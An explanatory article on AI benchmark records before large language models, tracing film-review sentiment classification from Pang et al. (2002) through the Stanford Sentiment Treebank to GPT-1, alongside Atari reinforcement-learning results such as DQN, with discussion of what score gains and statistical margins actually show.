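# AI benchmark records before large language models: sentiment classification and Atari games

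## What a benchmark result was before large language models

In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a fixed task that researchers use to compare systems, with set data or environments and a set scoring method. From about 2002 to 2020, the field reported much of its progress as record scores on single benchmarks. Two of the best-known tasks were sentiment classification, which means labeling a text such as a film review as positive or negative, and playing video games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The programs that held these records in the 2010s usually did only one task, whereas a large language model learns from an enormous body of text and will attempt almost any task a user can describe.

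*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) names four parts of a typical benchmark: a problem to learn, a standard dataset split into two portions, a metric that turns a system's answers into a number, and a public ranking by that number. Its example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The problem is to identify the digit in each image, and the metric is accuracy, the share of right answers. Current methods reach about 99.87%, so researchers regard MNIST as solved. The best published score at a given time is called the state of the art, or the record. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, by Raji, Bender and colleagues, reserves the word "benchmark" for data and a metric that a research community has adopted as its shared means of comparison.

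### The life of a result

Suppose a doctoral student in 2014 has an idea for a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers (its weights). The student hopes the new design will handle word order better than older ones, and starts with a public dataset of film reviews that people have marked positive or negative. The network learns from most of the reviews, which form the training set. The student keeps the rest, the test set, out of training and uses them only to measure performance. After training, the network labels, say, 88% of the test reviews correctly. The best published system got 87%, so the student writes a paper with the new figure in bold in its results table.

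For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. One complained that the immediate goal of the typical paper was to "get another 2% and get the boldface black entry on the table". Others praised benchmarks for bringing researchers together and for weeding out methods that were elegant but worked poorly.

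The procedure depends on keeping the test set separate from the training data. A program could memorise every training review and its label and score 100% on them without learning anything about praise or blame. Reviews it was not trained on are a fairer test, and the score on them can serve as an estimate of how the program would do on all reviews of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka give sufficient conditions for that estimate: the test data played no part in building the model, the examples are independent draws from a single source, and there are enough of them. The number of examples matters more than one would guess from a table of results. On a test of 1,000 reviews, a program with a true accuracy of 87% will usually score between 85% and 89%, depending on which reviews are drawn, so the student's gain of one point might vanish on another thousand reviews.

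Atari researchers followed much the same routine. They chose a set of games, trained a program on each, averaged its scores over a number of test rounds, and compared the averages with published ones.

### Learning from labels and learning from points

The student's network learns by supervised learning, which means it learns from examples labelled with the right answer. Suppose one training review reads "The plot creaks, but the two leads are a joy" and is labelled positive. The network turns the words into numbers and uses its weights to compute a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the review is positive. Early in training, it might output 0.3. A positive label counts as 1, so the error is large, and the training procedure adjusts every weight slightly to bring the output closer to 1. After many thousands of such corrections, "creaks" lowers the output, "joy" raises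 it, and the network may also have learned that the words after "but" tend to matter more.

In reinforcement learning nobody supplies the right answers. A program, which researchers call the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In the Atari game Space Invaders, the agent receives the image on the screen, chooses a joystick move and gets a reward equal to the change in the game's score. A shot that leaves the cannon now may hit an alien only several moves later, so the agent has to give credit to the earlier move. The usual device is to maximise a discounted sum of all future rewards:

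return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ is a number a little below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, ten points that arrive three steps after the next reward add 10 × 0.9³, or about 7.3, to the return. Training changes the weights so that the agent more often chooses moves that lead to higher returns.

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain why learning from rewards is harder than learning from labels. Thousands of time steps can separate an action from its reward, and the reward is often rare and noisy. The data also change as the agent learns. For example, an agent that has come to favour moving left will mostly see the left side of the screen, so its next training data will mostly come from there.

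The two kinds of learning also led to different tests. Researchers tested sentiment classifiers on reviews the classifiers had never seen, but usually tested Atari agents on the same game they had trained on. *Policy Distillation* (2015) warns that many of these games are so predictable that an agent could memorise a sequence of moves and replay it.

### General algorithms and general systems

DQN (deep Q-network) is the Atari program that Mnih and colleagues at the company DeepMind introduced in 2013. They used the same network design, learning algorithm and settings for seven games, and gave the program no game-specific information. DQN is therefore a general algorithm, which researchers can run afresh on many tasks, but not a general system, which would be a single trained model that does many tasks. Each game needed its own training run, which produced a separate set of weights. According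 to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, "a network trained for one game could not play another game well".

Sentiment classifiers were narrow in the same way. The student could train the same design again to sort news stories by topic or catch spam, but the finished sentiment network could only answer "positive" or "negative", even when given a recipe or a tax form. A high score by such a system is a narrow result, meaning that the system was trained for one task and the score is no evidence that it can do others.

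The word "benchmark" can mislead here because it came from computing, where engineers benchmark a finished machine by timing it on a known workload. Schlangen (2020) points out in *Targeting the Benchmark* that language researchers, by contrast, used their benchmarks for both training and testing. Such a test can show how well an algorithm learns a skill from a particular dataset, but not how much of that skill an existing system has, since there was no working system before training. Schlangen compares the practice to a school that raises its scores by preparing pupils specifically for the tests, which most people would think undermines the value of the tests.

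Some networks were exceptions and learned to play many games. *Policy Distillation* trained a separate DQN agent for each of ten games and then trained one larger network to imitate all ten, with a separate output layer for each game. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, went further and trained a single network on 57 Atari games at once. The main obstacle was that games award points on very different scales, so a game with large or frequent rewards dominates the training. Their method rescales the learning signal separately for each game. The network's median human-normalised score, on which random play is 0% and a chosen human baseline is 100%, was 110% across the 57 games, compared with about 60% for the best earlier single network. The system was general within Atari, but it had trained on all 57 games, so the result does not measure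 how well it would play a new one.

Hessel and colleagues still described the usual state of the field in one line: "the learning algorithm is general, but each solution is not".

### Three claims that a record can support

A new record can support a claim about the score, the method or progress toward general ability. These claims require quite different evidence, and much of the confusion about benchmark results comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

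The claim about the score is that this system did better on this test than any earlier system. It holds as long as the test was clean. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues), a review of 107 papers on evaluation in machine learning, reports that a tenth of the test images in one popular collection had duplicates in the training set. It also discusses the worry that researchers make a test set less reliable by repeatedly using it to choose between models. Studies of several popular benchmarks found surprisingly little harm from this, even after a decade of reuse.

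Researchers who set a record normally want to establish that their method is better, meaning that the new idea caused the gain and would help elsewhere. This requires a fair comparison, and Liao and colleagues give reasons to doubt that comparisons were always fair. On one simulated control task, two versions of the code for the same reinforcement-learning algorithm earned average rewards of nearly 2,000 and 500. In research on recommender systems, a carefully tuned older method beat all the newer ones. A record can come from better engineering or more patient tuning, and readers can't tell which from the table of results.

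But there is also good evidence that benchmark rankings hold up on new data. When other researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, the leading image-recognition benchmark of the 2010s, accuracies fell by 11% to 14%, but the order of the models stayed the same. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a harder test. Researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs from scratch on a deliberately different set of images and got the same ranking again. The essay concludes that rankings carry over between datasets but absolute scores do not. If that is right, it is safer to read a record as "method A beats method B" than as "machines can now do this with 95% accuracy". This evidence comes from images, however, and Atari offers at least one early counterexample. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf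 and colleagues (2012) tested a method that picks out objects on the screen. It did reasonably well on the five games they had used for tuning, but its performance dropped sharply on games they had held back.

The broadest claim was about general ability. Raji and colleagues argue that the field routinely treated records on a few influential benchmarks as steps toward flexible, general AI, although the benchmark tasks were often simply the ones for which data was easy to get. An earlier version of their paper cites Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI, who in 2018 pointed to results on image, language and game benchmarks as support for the view that artificial general intelligence was possible in the short term. Models that attempt nearly any task did arrive within a few years, so the expectation was not foolish. But the record-holding systems of 2018 were not developing into such models,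 and their scores could not have shown how those models would come about. For language, Schlangen points out that nobody had a theory of how competence divides into separate abilities, so nobody could say how much success at one task implied about performance on another.

Atari results were especially easy to misread, because "general" could describe either the algorithm or the trained system. *From Pixels to Actions*, Google Research's own account of DQN, calls the work the first demonstration of "a general purpose learning agent". That is defensible as a description of the learning procedure, but no single trained program moved from game to game.

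### Why film reviews and Atari games

The two tasks are useful to compare because they were designed with opposite aims. A sentiment benchmark such as the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a 2013 dataset of sentences from film reviews, is a fixed set of labeled texts. It tests one skill in one language, mostly on one subject.

Bellemare and colleagues, by contrast, proposed Atari as a test of general competence. Their Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is software that turns Atari 2600 games into reinforcement-learning tasks. They argued that researchers could never establish generality with a handful of test problems they had chosen themselves. They wanted tasks that were varied, interesting enough to resemble situations an agent might face in practice, and created by an independent party, so that nobody could design the test to suit a favoured method. The console had more than 500 games, including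 shooters, puzzles and sports, which commercial studios had made for human players. As a safeguard, the ALE proposal called for researchers to tune a method on a few games and then run it, ideally once, on games they had not used for tuning. The original experiments used five games for tuning and fifty for testing. The agent trained from scratch on each of the fifty before being scored, so the experiments tested whether the algorithm was general and left open whether one trained agent could do many things.

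Bellemare and colleagues called competence across Atari games a stepping stone toward the distant goal of general competence. Some later papers made stronger claims. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) states that an algorithm able to play the full range of Atari games can count as generally competent, and *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) credits the software with pushing researchers to build more generally competent agents.

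The difference in ambition also affects how much a narrow result is worth. A shop with ten thousand customer reviews to sort can use a sentiment classifier that does nothing else. Hardly anyone needs a machine to play Space Invaders, so an Atari record is valuable almost entirely for what it indicates about the method used.

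## Film-review sentiment and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, 2002 to 2016

Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan asked in *Thumbs up?* (2002) whether methods for sorting documents by topic could also sort them by opinion. They took film reviews from the archive of an internet newsgroup where many reviewers gave star ratings. A program could convert these ratings into labels and delete them from the text so that a classifier could not use them, which left little need for labelling by hand. The collection contained 1,301 positive and 752 negative reviews by 144 people, with a cap on the number from any one author. For the experiments, the researchers drew 700 of each at random, so that guessing would score 50%.

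The researchers first tested how well people could choose useful words by intuition. Two graduate students each listed words they expected to find in good and bad reviews, such as "dazzling" and "hideous", and a program counted which side had more matches. The lists were 58% and 64% accurate. The main problem was ties, which made up 75% of the results with the first list, mostly because the reviews contained none of the listed words. The researchers then wrote a third list of 14 items after looking at word counts in the data, including the test reviews, and it was 69% accurate. It included "still" and the question mark, which few people would think of unprompted. "Still" appears in sentences that praise a film despite its faults, and question marks appear in sentences like "What was the director thinking?"

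The learning methods found such clues automatically. Each review became a record of which of 16,165 words it contained, with no information about their order except a tag on words that followed a negation such as "not". Three standard methods then learned from the labelled reviews:

- Naive Bayes treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. If "boring" appears in 12% of negative reviews and 3% of positive ones, its presence multiplies the odds of a negative review by four. The method multiplies the odds for all the words together, as if they were independent, which they are not.
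- Maximum entropy classification also gives each word a weight, but fits all the weights jointly and so doesn't need the words to be independent.
- A support vector machine treats each review as a point in a space with one dimension per word, and looks for the boundary that separates the two classes by the widest margin.

Naive Bayes, maximum entropy and the support vector machine reached accuracies of 81.0%, 80.4% and 82.9%, respectively. Adding pairs of adjacent words did not improve the support vector machine, which scored 82.7%. Restricting it to adjectives, which make up nearly all of the students' word lists, lowered its accuracy to 75.1%, while using the same number of the most common words of any kind gave 81.4%.

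Similar methods had reached 90% accuracy or more on some topic-sorting tasks, so classifying opinion seemed harder. Pang and colleagues traced part of the difficulty to a pattern they called "thwarted expectations". A reviewer might praise the plot, the lead and the supporting cast, but then say the film fails anyway. Most of the words in such a review are favourable, so a program that ignores word order is unlikely to detect that the last sentence outweighs the praise.

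### What the labels left out

Taking labels from star ratings also shaped the task. Pang and colleagues dropped the neutral reviews, so the program always had to choose between positive and negative. A mixed review got whichever label its stars implied. The data could include sarcastic reviews, but a single overall accuracy figure doesn't show how well a program classified them.

The reviews were also all about films. Turney's 2002 paper, *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?*, tested a method that needed no labelled reviews. The method scored phrases by whether they were more strongly associated with the word "excellent" or the word "poor". On 410 reviews from four domains, its accuracy ranged from 84% for cars to 66% for films. Because accuracy varied this much by subject, a film-review score was weak evidence about sentiment in general.

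Later datasets were larger but built in much the same way. Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*, introduced a collection from the film site IMDb as a "more robust benchmark", with 25,000 labelled reviews for training and 25,000 for testing. The notes distributed with the data, *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, define a negative review as one scoring 4 or less out of 10 and a positive one as 7 or more. Reviews in between were left out of both sets, and Stanford's page for the dataset describes the rest as "highly polar". The compilers also made sure that no film appears in both sets, so a program gains little by memorising that a certain title or character goes with good reviews.

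### A label for every phrase

By 2013, accuracy on single sentences had stayed below 80% for several years. A long review usually contains a few strong words that reveal its sentiment, but a sentence may contain only one, and a "not" in front of it can reverse its meaning. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues argued in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (2013) that progress required data showing how the parts of a sentence combine, and they created the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) to provide it.

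The Stanford Sentiment Treebank was built from 10,662 excerpts from reviews on the website Rotten Tomatoes. A parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, split these into 11,855 sentences and divided each sentence into nested phrases, down to single words. This gave 215,154 distinct phrases. Three paid workers rated each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive, producing about 645,000 ratings. They saw the phrases in random order so that the rest of the sentence would not influence them. This cost far more than taking labels from star ratings. The new labels also record how readers interpreted the words, rather than the reviewer's verdict on the film, as the old ones did.

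The slider had 25 positions, but most people chose one of five, so the main version of the task has five classes: very negative, negative, neutral, positive and very positive. The two-class version, SST-2, combines very negative with negative and very positive with positive, and drops the neutral sentences, about 20% of the total. It has 6,920 sentences for training, 872 for tuning and 1,821 for testing. Most of the well-known records are on SST-2.

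Socher and colleagues also built a network to use the phrase labels. It represents each word as a vector, a list of 25 to 35 numbers, and combines vectors in the order given by the parse. In "not very good", the parser groups "very" with "good", so the network first combines the vectors of those two words into a vector for "very good", then combines that with the vector for "not". At every step, a small classifier predicts a sentiment label from the resulting vector. In the paper's illustration, "good" is positive, "very good" is very positive, and "not very good" is negative. Because the treebank has a label for each of these phrases, training can correct an error at the step where it arises.

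In an ordinary recursive network, the vector p for a phrase with parts b and c is

p = f(W[b; c])

where [b; c] is the two lists joined end to end, W is a table of learned weights, and f squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1. Before the squeezing, this is only a weighted sum, and a weighted sum deals badly with negation. Suppose a single number stands for sentiment, with "very good" at 0.8 and "terrible" at −0.8. If "not" subtracts 1.24, "not very good" comes out at −0.44, which is sensible. But "not terrible" comes out at −2.04, much worse than "terrible".

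The new design, the recursive neural tensor network, adds a term in which the parts multiply each other:

p = f([b; c]ᵀV[b; c] + W[b; c])

V is a stack of weight tables, one for each number in the output. In the toy example, "not" could now subtract both 0.2 and 1.3 times the sentiment of what follows. Then "not very good" is 0.8 − 0.2 − 1.04 = −0.44, as before, while "not terrible" is −0.8 − 0.2 + 1.04 = 0.04, or roughly neutral. Readers judged such phrases similarly, taking the negation of a negative sentence as less bad but not necessarily as praise.

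The network scored 85.4% on the two-class test, which the paper presents as a jump from 80%, but the new design accounts for only a little over two points of that gain. Naive Bayes with word pairs, a much older method, reached 83.1% when trained on the same phrase labels, and an earlier recursive network from the same group reached 82.9%. The test had also probably become easier, because it no longer included sentences that readers found neutral.

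Two smaller tests give a better idea of what the new network had learned. Socher and colleagues took 21 positive sentences and their negations and checked whether each system changed its label from positive to negative. The network did so for 15 of the 21 and Naive Bayes for 4. They also tested 131 sentences of the form "X but Y", where a system had to label both halves correctly and give the whole sentence the second half's label. The network got 41% right and Naive Bayes 27%. The network had set a record of 85.4% but still failed on most sentences of this very common type, though the scoring was strict.

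### From 85% to 90%

The next records came within months of one another, and most did not use the parser. Kalchbrenner, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2014), in *A Convolutional Neural Network for Modelling Sentences*, used a design borrowed from image recognition and reached 86.8%. Le and Mikolov (2014), in *Distributed Representations of Sentences and Documents*, reached 87.8% with paragraph vectors. Their method gives every text its own vector, which is trained to help predict the next word from several consecutive words before it. All texts share the same word vectors, so each text's own vector comes to hold whatever else helps the prediction, such as topic or tone. To classify a new sentence, the program keeps everything it has learned fixed, fits a new vector to the sentence, and passes that vector to a simple classifier.

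*Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) reported 88.1% with a simpler convolutional network. The network slides small pattern detectors, called filters, along the sentence in windows of three, four and five words. Each filter produces a high value where the words match its pattern, and the network keeps only that filter's highest value. There are 100 filters for each window size, so each sentence becomes a list of 300 numbers, from which a final layer computes the label.

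Kim started from word vectors that other researchers had trained on 100 billion words of Google News, and these vectors mattered more than the filters. The same network scored 82.7% with random starting vectors, below Naive Bayes with word pairs. It scored 86.8% with the news vectors left fixed and 87.2% when they were adjusted during training. The record of 88.1% came from a variant with two copies of the vectors, one fixed and one adjustable. This variant did slightly worse than the version with one adjustable copy on an older set of film-review sentences, and Kim called the comparison "mixed". The nearest neighbour of "bad" in the news vectors was "good", because the two words occur in similar contexts, but after training on SST it was "terrible".

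*Improved Semantic Representations From Tree-Structured Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (Tai, Socher and Manning, 2015) returned to parse trees. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, normally processes a sentence word by word while carrying a memory forward, and learned gates control how much to keep, add and output. In the tree version, each phrase takes its memory from the two phrases inside it, with a separate gate for each, so the network can keep one and discard the other. The tree version set a record of 51.0% on the five-class task and averaged 88.0% on the two-class task, only matching the best existing results there.

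Tai and colleagues gave all their networks about the same number of weights, so comparing the scores gives a fairly good estimate of how much the tree structure helped. The tree network averaged about 88%, against 87.5% for a pair of ordinary LSTMs, one running forwards and one backwards. It averaged only 82.0% when it started from random word vectors instead of vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text. In both Kim's and Tai's experiments, the outside text behind the word vectors raised the score more than the network design did, although researchers in these years presented their papers as a contest between designs.

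Looks, Herreshoff and colleagues (2017) took the supervised record past 90% in *Deep Learning with Dynamic Computation Graphs*, which presented a software library for networks whose shape changes with each input. To demonstrate the library, they trained 30 tree-structured LSTMs separately and pooled their answers, and this ensemble scored 90.2%. They wrote that the models were not particularly original and that the record "is not really the point here". Within months, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) beat it with 91.8% in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*.

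### The IMDb result that depended on file order

Le and Mikolov had also tested paragraph vectors on the IMDb reviews. They reported an error rate of 7.42%, or 92.58% accuracy, against 91.22% for the best earlier system, a linear classifier that used single words and word pairs. The result seemed to show that learned representations could beat word counts on long texts, where word counts had been hard to improve on.

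In *Ensemble of Generative and Discriminative Techniques for Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews*, Mesnil, Mikolov and colleagues (2014) tried to reproduce the 92.6% that Quoc Le and Tomas Mikolov had reported for paragraph vectors, but their version reached 88.73%. They also followed a suggestion from Le about how to train the vectors. In a footnote, they report that this setting produced 92.6% only when the training and test data were not shuffled, so they consider the result invalid.

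The order of the files should not affect the results of a sound method. It likely does here because the dataset stores positive and negative reviews in separate folders. A program that reads the folders in turn processes thousands of positive reviews and then thousands of negative ones. Its shared weights keep changing, so reviews may end up with similar vectors just because they were processed at about the same time. If the test reviews are processed in the same sorted order, their vectors carry a trace of their folder, and the classifier can use this trace to recover the label unless shuffling has removed it.

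Mesnil and colleagues used a simpler final classifier than Le and Mikolov, which might explain a little of the gap. The gap was nearly four points, too large to be due to chance, which moves a score of this size by only about 0.2 points on 25,000 test reviews. The linear classifier on word counts did better than before, reaching 91.87% with three-word sequences added. Combining it with paragraph vectors and a language model gave 92.57%, almost exactly the disputed figure. The later paper *Learning Document Embeddings by Predicting N-grams for Sentiment Classification* reports that document vectors trained to predict short word sequences beat the word-count models on these reviews.

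The failed replication covered only IMDb, so it did not test the 87.8% on SST-2, which both Kim and Tai et al. list as published. Le was more guarded about the original sentiment tests a year later, when *Document Embedding with Paragraph Vectors* (Dai, Olah and Le, 2015) called them encouraging but "rather narrow".

### How large a lead has to be

The standard error measures how much even a clean score would typically vary from one random set of test sentences to another. For a system with accuracy p on n sentences, it is

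√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,821) ≈ 0.007

for 90% accuracy on SST-2, or 0.7 percentage points. The usual 95% range is about two standard errors either way, so a measured 90% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 88.6% to 91.4%. At 88% the standard error is slightly larger, about 0.76 points.

The leads in the record sequence look small beside this. The last column below converts them into test sentences.

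| Source | System | Accuracy on SST-2 | Change from previous best | In sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socher and colleagues | Recursive tensor network | 85.4% | | |
| Kalchbrenner and colleagues | Convolutional network | 86.8% | +1.4 | about 25 |
| Le and Mikolov | Paragraph vectors | 87.8% | +1.0 | about 18 |
| Kim | Convolutional network with news vectors | 88.1% | +0.3 | about 5 |
| Tai and colleagues | Tree-structured LSTM, mean of five runs | 88.0% | −0.1 | about −2 |
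| Looks and colleagues | Ensemble of 30 tree-structured LSTMs | 90.2% | +2.1 | about 38 |

If two systems scoring near 88% had been tested on separate sets of this size, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.1 points, and a lead would need to be about 2.1 points to be distinguishable from chance. None of the gains in 2014 was that large, and the last gain only just reaches it. The total gain, from 85.4% to 90.2%, is more than four standard errors, so the field made progress on this test, but we can't tell from the table which of the papers in between contributed to it.

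Training also adds noise, because a network's score depends on the random weights it starts from. Tai and colleagues trained each of their networks five times and published the spread, which few others did. On the two-class task, the standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.3 points to 1 point, so an ordinary difference between two runs of the same system could exceed Kim's lead over paragraph vectors. A group that published the best of many runs would also get a higher score from this noise.

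The calculation for separate tests is too pessimistic in one respect. All these systems labelled the same 1,821 sentences, and easy sentences that both systems get right, or hopeless ones that both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. A paired comparison looks only at the sentences where exactly one of the two is right. In McNemar's test, the standard method, b is the number that only the first system gets right and c the number that only the second gets right, and the test statistic is

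z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A value of z above about 2 is unlikely to be chance. Whether a lead of 18 sentences, or one percentage point, passes this test depends on how many sentences the systems differ on. If they differ on 60 and split them 39 to 21, z is 18/√60, or 2.3, and the lead is probably real. If they differ on 200 and split them 109 to 91, z is only 1.3. Results tables give only total accuracies, so a reader needs each system's answers sentence by sentence to tell these cases apart. The smallest lead, five or six sentences between Kim's network and paragraph vectors, could pass only if the two had differed on fewer than about ten of the 1,821 sentences, which is very unlikely for such different designs.

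## OpenAI's sentiment neuron and the move to pretraining, 2017 to 2020

In April 2017, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever of OpenAI set a record of 91.8% on SST-2 with a network that had learned from 82 million product reviews without sentiment labels. Earlier systems had taken word vectors from outside text and learned the rest from labelled film reviews. The OpenAI researchers did nearly all of the training on outside text and used labels only at the end. By late 2019, much larger models trained in roughly the same order had brought scores close to the human level.

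### Predicting the next character

Earlier attempts to learn sentence vectors without labels had mostly performed worse than supervised systems. Radford and colleagues suspected that the networks were too small and the training text unsuitable. Researchers had trained one well-known system on novels, which contain little that resembles a customer's opinion of a product. Radford's team trained its network on text close to the task, about 38 billion characters of Amazon reviews from 1996 to 2014.

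The network was a multiplicative LSTM, a variant in which each new character multiplies the memory carried over from earlier ones, so different characters can change the memory in different ways. It learned faster than an ordinary LSTM in trials. Its memory had 4,096 units, each holding one number, and its only task was to predict the next character. If a review begins "The handle snapped on day two. I would", the network assigns a probability to every character that could come next. Training takes the actual next character in the text as the right answer and adjusts the weights to make it more probable. After a complaint, the "n" of "not" is more likely than the "r" of "recommend", so a network that tracks tone will predict slightly better.

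One pass through the reviews took a month on four graphics processors. By then the network averaged 1.12 bits per character, equivalent to giving the correct character a probability of about 46%.

The researchers then froze the network. To classify a sentence, they reset the memory to zero, ran the sentence through one character at a time, and recorded the 4,096 numbers in memory at the end, h₁ to h₄₀₉₆. A simple classifier turned these into a probability:

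P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆))

The labelled sentences determine only b and the weights w. With thousands of weights and few labels, a classifier can fit chance patterns in the sample. The researchers therefore added an L1 penalty, proportional to |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₄₀₉₆|, which sets most weights to exactly zero and keeps only those that clearly reduce the error.

Radford and colleagues scored 91.8% on SST-2, against 90.2% for the ensemble of 30 tree-structured networks. They used only whole-sentence labels and ignored the treebank's phrase labels and parse trees. Their lead was about 29 test sentences, or 1.7 standard errors if one treats the two scores as separate tests, so it could be partly luck.

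The reduction in labels is much harder to attribute to luck. According to OpenAI's post *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the new system needed 11 labelled sentences to match Kim's convolutional network and 232 to match the ensemble, while both earlier systems had trained on all 6,920. These figures come from curves averaged over 100 runs, so they don't depend on a lucky choice of sentences.

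### The sentiment neuron

The classifier gave weight to surprisingly few of the 4,096 units, and when the researchers investigated why, they found one that tracked sentiment by itself. On the long IMDb reviews, the distribution of its final values had two separate peaks, one for negative reviews and one for positive. Classifying the IMDb test reviews only by whether this unit was above or below a threshold gave 92.30% accuracy. A classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%, a difference of about 145 reviews in 25,000. The single unit beat the best word-sequence classifier from Mesnil and colleagues, which scored 91.87%, but fell short of the 94.09% record for systems that also learned from unlabelled reviews.

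The unit's value changed as the network processed a review, moving sharply at words like "best" and "horrendous". In the sentence "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", it fell after "lost" and fell further at the end, although "in the film" is neutral. This is a single example, but a running total of word scores would not fall on neutral words.

Radford and colleagues also tested whether the sentiment unit affects the text the network generates, since a unit can track sentiment without influencing the output. The network generates text by repeatedly sampling a character from its predicted probabilities and feeding it back in as input. The researchers fixed the unit at 1 or −1 during this process. One sample with the unit at 1 begins "Best hammock ever!", and one with the unit at −1 includes "A waste of time and money". The control was imperfect, as another sample at −1 opens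 with "Great little item" before complaining that the item is hard to attach to a crib. The paper includes only a handful of random samples for each setting and no success rate, so the test shows that the unit influences tone but not how reliably.

The researchers had not expected this and called the cause an open question. They suggested that tracking sentiment helps predict a review's text because sentiment is such a large part of it. They also noted that an LSTM's gates act on each unit separately, which may favour storing one concept in one unit.

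### Where the network did less well

The system's results on the paper's other tests were uneven. It set records on short film-review sentences (86.9%, against 83.1% before) and on product reviews (91.4%, against 86.3%), although the product reviews almost certainly overlapped with its training text. It fell short of the best supervised system at telling subjective sentences from objective ones, and on a dataset of opinion phrases, where it scored 88.5% against 93.3%. It also did poorly at judging how close two descriptions of images or videos were in meaning. Its scores had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings, against 0.87 for the tree-structured LSTM of Tai and colleagues. Even on the Stanford treebank it missed the five-class record, with 52.9% against 53.6%, which the researchers found confusing.

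The network's clearest limit appeared on a set of 598,000 Yelp business reviews. After about ten labelled examples, accuracy rose by only a little over one point as the number of labels grew ten-thousandfold. It ended at 95.22%, just below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that counted word sequences. Radford and colleagues called this a "capacity ceiling" and offered several explanations. The product reviews used for training seldom mention hospitality or atmosphere, which matter in restaurant reviews. The network worked one character at a time and seemed to give the most weight to the last few sentences of a long review. Because the network stayed frozen, extra labels could improve only the simple classifier on top.

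A wider version of the model did better on long reviews. OpenAI's *Block Sparse GPU Kernels* presents software for networks in which most of the connections are missing, so they can have more units for the same amount of computation. A network with almost 20,000 units and the same set-up as before lowered the error rate on IMDb to 5.01%, from a previous best of 5.91%.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

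Pretraining means first training a network on a broad task for which data is plentiful, such as predicting text. Researchers can then freeze the network and fit a classifier to its output, as OpenAI did, or fine-tune it by continuing to train the whole network on labelled examples of the task they care about. Fine-tuning can reshape the stored features to suit the task, but if the adjustments are too large, the network loses what it learned in pretraining, a failure called catastrophic forgetting.

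Fine-tuning was already routine in image recognition. Andrew Dai and Quoc Le had tried it with a language model in 2015, but needed millions of documents of the same kind as the target task. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, wrote that language researchers mostly thought the approach unhelpful, and argued that the fault lay in how people did it. Their method, ULMFiT, has three stages:

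1. Train an LSTM to predict the next word in 28,595 Wikipedia articles, about 103 million words.
2. Continue the same next-word training on text from the target task, such as film reviews, still without labels.
3. Add a small classifier and train on the labels. At first only the last layer may change, then the last two, and so on downward. Lower layers, which hold more general features, change more slowly, each at a rate 2.6 times smaller than the layer above.

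ULMFiT had an error rate of 4.6% on IMDb. Howard and Ruder compared this with an earlier best of 5.9%, apparently unaware of OpenAI's 5.01%, so the improvement was smaller than they reported. Their figure also came from averaging two models, one reading forwards and one backwards. A single model had an error rate of 5.3%, which was worse than OpenAI's. On Yelp, ULMFiT reached 97.8% accuracy, well above the ceiling of OpenAI's frozen network, but a network trained on the Yelp labels alone had already reached 97.4%. Pretraining therefore added little on a dataset with over half a million labels.

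Pretraining helped far more when labels were scarce. With 100 labelled IMDb reviews, ULMFiT matched a network trained from scratch on 1,000. When it also used 50,000 unlabelled reviews in the second stage, it matched one trained on 10,000. On a set of 5,500 questions sorted by type, Wikipedia pretraining cut the error rate on held-out examples from 10.7% to 5.7%. Howard and Ruder used the same network and mostly the same settings on all six datasets, which covered sentiment, topics and question types. They did not test on SST-2.

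### GPT-1 and the record it missed

In 2018, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, presented the model now known as GPT-1. It replaced the LSTM with a transformer, a design in which each position in a text can draw directly on every earlier position, rather than on a memory passed along word by word. Pretraining on more than 7,000 unpublished books maximised

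L₁ = Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁)

where uᵢ is a word or piece of a word and the k pieces before it are the context. The logarithm is close to zero when the model gives the actual next piece a high probability and very negative when it gives it a low one. Fine-tuning then maximised

L₂ = Σ log P(y | x₁, …, xₘ)

where x₁ to xₘ is a labelled text and y is its label. In practice, the researchers maximised L₂ + 0.5 L₁, so that the model kept practising text prediction while it learned the task. The only new weights were those of a final layer and of a few markers that separate parts of the input.

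GPT-1 set records on 9 of 12 datasets. It improved the best score by 8.9 points at choosing the right ending for a short story and by 5.7 points on questions from school reading exams. It fell short on SST-2, scoring 91.3%, slightly below the 91.8% of the original sentiment neuron network. The record was 93.2%, which the GPT-1 paper credits to OpenAI's own sparse network, a wider successor of the original. Leaving out the extra prediction term would have raised GPT-1's score only to 92.0%.

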